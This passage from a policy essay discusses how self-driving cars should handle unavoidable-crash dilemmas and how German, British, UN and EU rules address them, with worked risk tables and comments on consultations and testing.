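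The order of the questions affects the panel's decision. If the panel first adopts the principle of minimising expected deaths, the car hits the barrier and the panel never considers involvement. If it first adopts the causal account of involvement, it will require the car to keep its course without asking how many people are likely to die. The organisers should therefore present both principles together, with cases in which they conflict.

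A complete ban on adding danger to uninvolved people would also be unworkable in everyday traffic, because moving half a metre away from one person usually means moving closer to another. The ban needs a threshold below which a shift in risk doesn't count. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, similarly asks when a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. Agreement may be much easier when the risk to passengers is small. Seat belts and airbags protect them well at city speeds. If hitting the barrier carried a 2% risk of death instead of 50%, it would minimise expected deaths and be best for the worst-placed person, and most passengers who imagined themselves as pedestrians would favour it.

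Broad principles can hide disagreements that appear only in particular cases. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British fund for road research, reports that workshop participants in Reed and colleagues' project strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. But when survey respondents were asked to choose between breaking a road rule and causing an injury, they wanted the vehicle to minimise harm. The public could easily endorse both "obey the law" and "prevent injuries" without noticing that the two conflict in some cases, and engineers would have to discover this later.

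### Braking as the default

For the cases that remain, the leading proposal is Hölzer's, that the car should brake by default. Braking removes energy from the collision whatever the car is about to hit. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other road users may react unpredictably and the sensors may have missed somebody. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He adds that real dilemmas would mostly begin with somebody breaking the law, and that it seems wrong to make a law-abiding person in the next lane suffer for that.

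The proposal suits a divided public. It requires no information about who anyone is, and engineers can support it because it is predictable, Kantians because it doesn't use the cyclist to save someone else, and passengers because it protects them. It is also less vulnerable to faulty information, since sensors can miscount people and the decision in the example depends entirely on that number.

| Who is really in the road | Expected deaths if the car brakes and keeps its course | Expected deaths at the barrier |
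|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a false alarm) | 0 | 0.5 |
| One pedestrian | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Two pedestrians | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Three pedestrians | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Hitting the barrier is expected to save lives only if at least two people are there. If the sensors have detected either two pedestrians or a false alarm, hitting the barrier is better than braking only if the probability that the pedestrians are real exceeds 62.5%. A manufacturer with doubtful sensors should therefore make braking the default. But when a car has tracked two people clearly for a full second, their presence may be almost certain, and braking would then cause 0.3 more expected deaths each time than hitting the barrier. Hölzer defends the default only until cars can manage the uncertainties.

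Braking, too, favors some people over others. In the example, it leaves the passenger unharmed and puts the whole risk on the pedestrians, although the passenger's trip created the danger. The same will be true of most crashes between a car and a pedestrian. This is a serious objection to braking when the barrier would probably only bruise the passenger. If hitting the barrier carried a 2% risk of killing the passenger, a car that kept its course would cause 0.8 expected deaths to avoid 0.02.

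A better default would allow some evasion. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping that Hölzer cites permits a manoeuvre if it is at least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users, causes no collision with anyone else and doesn't force a car in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. That allows a swerve into empty space, which nobody should object to. Swerving into a barrier is a less clear case, because it is safer in total but less safe for the passenger. A public panel could usefully decide how much risk a passenger should accept to spare someone outside the car, and how certain the car's predictions must be before it acts.

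It could do even more good by discussing speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. From 30 mph, the car needs nearly 13 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 14 mph. From 20 mph, it stops in under 6 metres, so nobody has to decide whom to hit.

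## How lawmakers have set the rules so far

Lawmakers have set speed limits for more than a century, but driving software also raises questions they could mostly ignore before. Germany was the first country to pass a comprehensive law on self-driving vehicles. Britain is still writing its detailed rules, and whether a global regulation takes effect depends on how many countries object.

### Germany's ethics commission

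In July 2016 the German transport ministry asked an ethics commission to report on automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, and its members included lawyers and philosophers. The commission published its rules in 2017. The rules had no legal force, but they became the basis for the Autonomous Driving Act, which parliament passed in 2021 almost exactly as the government had drafted it.

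It was easy to agree that human life comes before animals and property, and that a car may not choose its victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition. How to treat the number of victims was harder to settle. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but adds that general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable". It also says that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

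According to Kirchmair, the commission's members couldn't agree on a justification for this rule. One argument drew on the Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The other argument was that, before anyone knows who the victims will be, a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it will eventually kill. Minimising the number of victims therefore need not violate anybody's dignity. The commission set out this second argument but did not accept its conclusion. It then conceded that a car already about to kill several people might be allowed to steer towards fewer, though it acknowledged that its experts disagreed.

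Kirchmair traces part of the confusion to criminal law. German lawyers have discussed cars that can't stop in time since 1915, when Josef Kohler described a driver who can only choose whom to hit. But Kohler was asking whether a court should punish the driver afterwards, and the commission warned that such verdicts don't translate into programs. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully. A court may still excuse the driver for having only a fraction of a second to react, whereas a legislature has years to consider the choice.

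### What the German Act took over

The Act requires every self-driving vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system and lists what the system must do. A 2022 decree added a requirement known as the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

| Question | Ethics commission, 2017 | Act of 2021 and decree of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People or property? | People first | People first |
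| May age or gender count? | No | No |
| May a car hit one person to save several? | No offsetting, with a disputed exception | No rule, beyond a duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| May a car sacrifice uninvolved people? | No | No general ban |
| May a car put its passengers first? | Passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves | It may not rank others' protection below theirs |

These omissions show most clearly in the case of the car that can hit two pedestrians, a cyclist on her own path or a concrete barrier. The commission's rule on uninvolved people would have excluded the cycle path, but the Act has no such rule. Its duty to reduce harm seems to favour the barrier, which has the fewest expected deaths. But if "harm" means the highest risk to any one person, the car should keep its course towards the pedestrians. The decree stops a manufacturer from choosing that course to favour the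 passenger, but not necessarily for another reason.

Parliament decided which facts about people a car must ignore, but companies still decide much of what the car does. Kirchmair objects because he thinks private companies have no right to make general decisions about life and death. He also argues that if the law leaves the matter open, the state still has to justify the deaths that a rule could have prevented.

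### German law and public opinion

Kirchmair finds a gap between the Act and the surveys, in which most people want cars to save the larger group. He thinks the law should probably move towards the public's view, mainly because of the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the size of the majority. But he thinks the Convention itself neither requires nor forbids programming cars to save the greater number.

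Kirchmair supports this with a case about the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces pumped gas into the building and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. A car that swerves likewise exposes someone to a risk instead of deliberately killing them. Kirchmair concedes one important difference: the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered, while a swerve does not help the cyclist it endangers.

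The gap is smaller than he suggests. His article relies on the Moral Machine and similar studies, but support for saving more lives fell to 60% in Bigman and Gray's main survey once people could choose equal treatment. The Act also leaves the question open, so a manufacturer could program its cars as most respondents want and argue that it was reducing harm. The real conflict is between the public and the German legal scholars who read human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives. Even Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, suspects that people can maintain that one life weighs as much as any number of lives only while such cases remain hypothetical.

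Parliament openly went against the Moral Machine's results on age. That is easier to defend because opinion on age shifts so much with the wording of the question that there was no stable majority to follow. As an elected body, parliament also had the authority to decide either way. Manufacturers can't claim that authority for their own decisions on questions parliament left open, such as whether a car may swerve onto a cycle path to save two pedestrians.

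### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain also began with lawyers. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on legal reform, spent four years reviewing self-driving vehicles. They consulted on three possible safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions therefore recommended in January 2022 that a minister should set the standard.

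The government of the day then proposed the first option. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Because respondents chose to take part, their views may not match opinion in the country. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

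The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the minister's safety principles to serve two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The principles guide the minister in deciding which vehicles to authorise and in judging the fleet's performance each year.

The department asked for evidence between June and September 2025. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that never get tired or drunk. Others thought it was already well above the average driver's standard and worried that raising it would delay the vehicles. On 17 June 2026 the government published ten draft principles, along with the results of its deliberative workshops, and opened the principles to comment until September. The Act requires the government to consult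 road users' organisations, safety groups and self-driving businesses, according to the minister's statement (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### Why the government did not go higher

The draft keeps the standard at the legal minimum, a level of safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers. The department gives three main reasons. Nobody has defined a higher standard. The UN's regulation uses much the same standard, so a higher one could burden developers with requirements they don't face elsewhere. Those requirements would also delay vehicles that are expected to save lives.

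The first reason is weak, because nobody has clearly defined "careful and competent" either. The department handles that problem by listing behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, and it could list more demanding ones. However, it points out that respondents named many of the same behaviours for both standards, which suggests that the standards differ in how well a vehicle must perform them. That difference would be hard to express without numbers.

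The UN's draft regulation is a better reason for caution, but it doesn't forbid a stricter standard. It would require safety "at least equivalent" to that of a competent and careful human driver. Britain could require more and accept the drawbacks of having different rules. The department prefers to align because common rules make it cheaper for companies to enter the market and help safety technology spread. That is a policy choice, and someone who lives beside a busy road might reasonably choose differently.

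The argument about delay depends on how long a stricter standard would delay the vehicles and how much safer it would make them. Suppose vehicles that meet the proposed standard would prevent 100 deaths a year, and a stricter standard would prevent 110 but start a year later. Under the stricter standard, 100 more people would die in the first year and 10 fewer in each year after that, so it would take ten more years to make up for the delay. If it prevented 150 deaths a year, it would take two. The consultation document doesn't estimate the delay or the safety gain, but it cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than among human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If one company's cars already do that well, a stricter standard might delay them very little, although it could keep out competitors with weaker systems.

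The department also rejected a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Its statistical reason is sound. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without killing anyone before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than that average. That is more than twice the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, and a small British pilot could not produce such evidence before authorisation. But this objection applies only to targets based on rare crashes, and an examiner can measure a minimum clearance or a maximum speed near a school in an afternoon.

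### What the draft would do for a cyclist

Two of the ten principles concern how safety is shared. Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, especially the people most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people, among others.

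These principles give cyclists a status in the British rules that a single overall crash rate would not, but it is less clear how much the principles protect them. The table gives invented figures for yearly injuries on the same roads with human drivers and with three self-driving fleets.

| | People in vehicles | Cyclists and pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
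| First fleet | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Second fleet | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Third fleet | 10 | 105 | 115 |

The first two fleets halve the total without increasing anyone's risk, so both seem to satisfy Principle 6, although the second gives nearly all the benefit to people in vehicles. The third increases the risk to cyclists and pedestrians by 5%. That breaks the promise to improve safety for all, but a manufacturer could argue that the increase isn't "disproportionate" when so many other people are safer. If the principle didn't include that word, the third fleet would clearly violate it.

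Principle 1 may help the cyclist more, though it sounds less like a moral rule. It requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. Since 2022 the Code has advised drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, to leave more at higher speeds, and to wait if they can't. Many human drivers ignore this advice, and doing so isn't automatically an offence. If the minister applies Principle 1 strictly, a self-driving car would have to stay behind the cyclist on a narrow road. The draft doesn't specify how a regulator should treat a car that follows the advice 95% of the time.

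### What the public could still change

Anyone could respond to the consultation, and the department said respondents needed no technical expertise. It asked whether the standard should be higher, whether Principles 6 and 7 protect everyone well enough, and how people would change the wording of each principle. It also asked about subjects it had left out, including explainability (the ability to show why a vehicle acted as it did), which the department thinks belongs elsewhere in the rules.

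Respondents could therefore have proposed deleting "disproportionate" or adding a clearance in metres. Only Parliament can lower the minimum in the Act or reopen the decision to allow the vehicles. The department must consult, but it doesn't have to follow the majority of replies. This is reasonable because a company or campaign can organise hundreds of replies.

The industry group ITS UK supports the draft in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Companies need these to know what they must prove. A cyclists' group could want them too, so that cyclists know what they can complain about.

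Under Lightwood's timetable, the final principles go to Parliament for approval in 2027, so people can still press their MPs about the wording. The department has promised a separate consultation on how authorisation will work. That consultation may matter more to the cyclist, because the authorisation process will determine what a vehicle must do to be authorised.

### The global regulation

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical standards for cars, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, credible tests, continuous monitoring and a device that records safety data. They must also show that the vehicle poses no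 "unreasonable risk".

The adopted rules are not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries that they have six months to object to the version that governs vehicle approvals. It fails if more than a fifth of them object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, though any country can decline to apply it. A parallel text covers countries, such as the United States, that don't belong to the same treaty. Each must put it into effect through its own procedures, and the American road-safety agency has published the draft for public comment, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

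Governments made the decision, but manufacturers' associations and campaign groups take part in the forum's meetings in Geneva without a vote. These groups can comment while the text is still open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the forum's working party was still changing the data recording requirements after a draft circulated in April 2026. An ordinary cyclist doesn't have this access and depends on an organisation that does to share her concerns.

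The parallel text relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single fixed measure of performance. A safety case suits a technology that changes quickly, because regulators don't have to predict every design. It also lets the manufacturer make the first judgment about which risks are reasonable. An official can reject that judgment, but a company that has analysed millions of miles of its own data will usually know more than the official.

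### Europe's rules and the committee

The European Union already had its own rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. The 2022 wording, which Kirchmair quotes, forbids weighing people by personal characteristics or ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. Under the rules, a vehicle should also take road users' vulnerability into account. Like the German Act, they don't settle whether a car may hit one person to save several. In 2020, an expert group had advised the Commission not to prescribe a solution for every dilemma and to involve the public in finding solutions.

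The sharpest dispute about how Europe makes such decisions concerns a driver-assistance system, not a self-driving vehicle. In spring 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved a Tesla system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to supervise. Member states must now vote on it in a technical committee. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, objected to "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

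In its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC explains that if the committee approves an exemption for new technology, EU law obliges the Commission to start changing the general rules to match. A vote on Tesla's system is therefore also a vote on hands-off driving in cities. Outside groups have no formal opportunity to question the evidence. ETSC wants public discussions first, and a vote only "once consensus is reached".

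The complaint about secrecy is strong, because people can't judge a decision without knowing what evidence the committee saw, and ETSC had to write to RDW to ask for it. The complaint that the committee is unelected is weaker, because its members represent governments that voters can remove. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that after pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers and reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, that lowers the car's top speed from 75 km/h to 55, which probably matters more to pedestrians than any rule for dilemma cases. But officials and Tesla negotiated the change without asking pedestrians whether 55 was acceptable.

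ETSC's letter calls for consensus without defining it, but seems to mean agreement among experts and organisations after discussion in a public forum. If every participant had to agree, Tesla could block a stricter rule and ETSC could block a looser one, so the existing rule would stay in force. Publishing the evidence and each country's reasons before the vote would address most of ETSC's complaint without giving anyone a veto.

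### Common rules and local control

The vote is due on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given. Under common rules, a country can therefore lose a technology its government wanted, or have to admit one its government voted against.

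Common rules have advantages. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers fear a car built for one market could be shut out of another. Small countries would struggle to examine complicated software alone. A faulty sensor is dangerous in the same way everywhere, and Portugal and Finland have little reason to set different rules about recording crash data.

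Clearance and speed are different, because they depend on the width of the streets, the number of cyclists and how much delay people will accept. Common and local rules conflict less here than they seem to, because a vehicle that has passed a common safety test must still obey the traffic law wherever it drives. German law, for example, requires drivers to leave 1.5 metres when passing cyclists in towns and 2 metres outside them. Software can switch between these distances as easily as it switches between speed limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that under the EU's 2022 rules, national requirements for the area where a vehicle operates still apply.

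It is probably best to test the machinery internationally and let residents decide how their streets are used. This division can fail if a government treats the UN's minimum standard as a reason not to require more, as Britain's did in its draft. Local traffic law could still include stricter requirements, but only if the body that makes it can resist a company's complaint that every extra rule costs money.

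### From a principle to a program

A principle can have the support of the public, parliament and every expert without changing how self-driving vehicles behave. Kirchmair argues that lawmakers have to "put numbers in the law" because software needs specific instructions, while people can follow general rules. In 2025, he developed this concern with Sütfeld and Bronson, arguing that a principle may never affect how a vehicle drives unless somebody specifies it precisely enough to program and test.

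The Mercedes rule is a good example. Suppose two engineers want to follow it when a car has to choose between these paths (the figures are invented).

| Path | Pedestrian's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Right | 2% | 4% | 6% |

The first engineer thinks protecting people equally means giving everyone's risk the same weight, so the car goes left. The second thinks it means never exposing the pedestrian to more danger than the passenger, so the car goes right. Both readings are sensible, and the decree doesn't specify which is correct.

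To write the rule precisely, lawmakers have to make several decisions, each of which affects who gets hurt. They have to specify what the car should measure, such as the risk of death or of any serious injury. They also have to specify how to compare the risks, how large a difference to allow, and how certain the software must be before it acts.

The rule also needs a test. Watching the car go left proves little, because a car that always favours its passenger would do the same. An examiner could then exchange the two people's risks:

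| Path | Pedestrian's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Right | 4% | 2% | 6% |

A car that weighs everyone equally goes left again, while one that favours its passenger now goes right. By running thousands of simulated pairs like this, a regulator could detect a bias without reading the software. That matters because many newer driving systems learn from examples, so their engineers can't point to a line of code that sets the passenger's weight.

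Britain regulates how self-driving vehicles behave, which helps because an examiner can observe behaviour in any kind of system. But an examiner can't test whether a car is "considerate" until someone defines the word as distances, speeds and waiting times. If the minister doesn't define it, the manufacturer will have to do so when programming the car.

Precise rules have drawbacks. A fixed clearance can be impossible to keep on a narrow lane or unnecessary beside a parked bicycle, and a company may design its cars to pass the published tests and do no better. Regulators can reduce these problems by varying the test scenarios and updating the numbers. Parliament could also set only the principle and a ceiling on risk in statute, and a regulator could publish the detailed figures for comment before they took effect.

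Regulators should consult cyclists on the specific rules as well as on the general principle. Cyclists and manufacturers would probably both agree that cars should be considerate, and would discover their disagreement only when the regulator proposed a specific distance, such as 1.2 metres.
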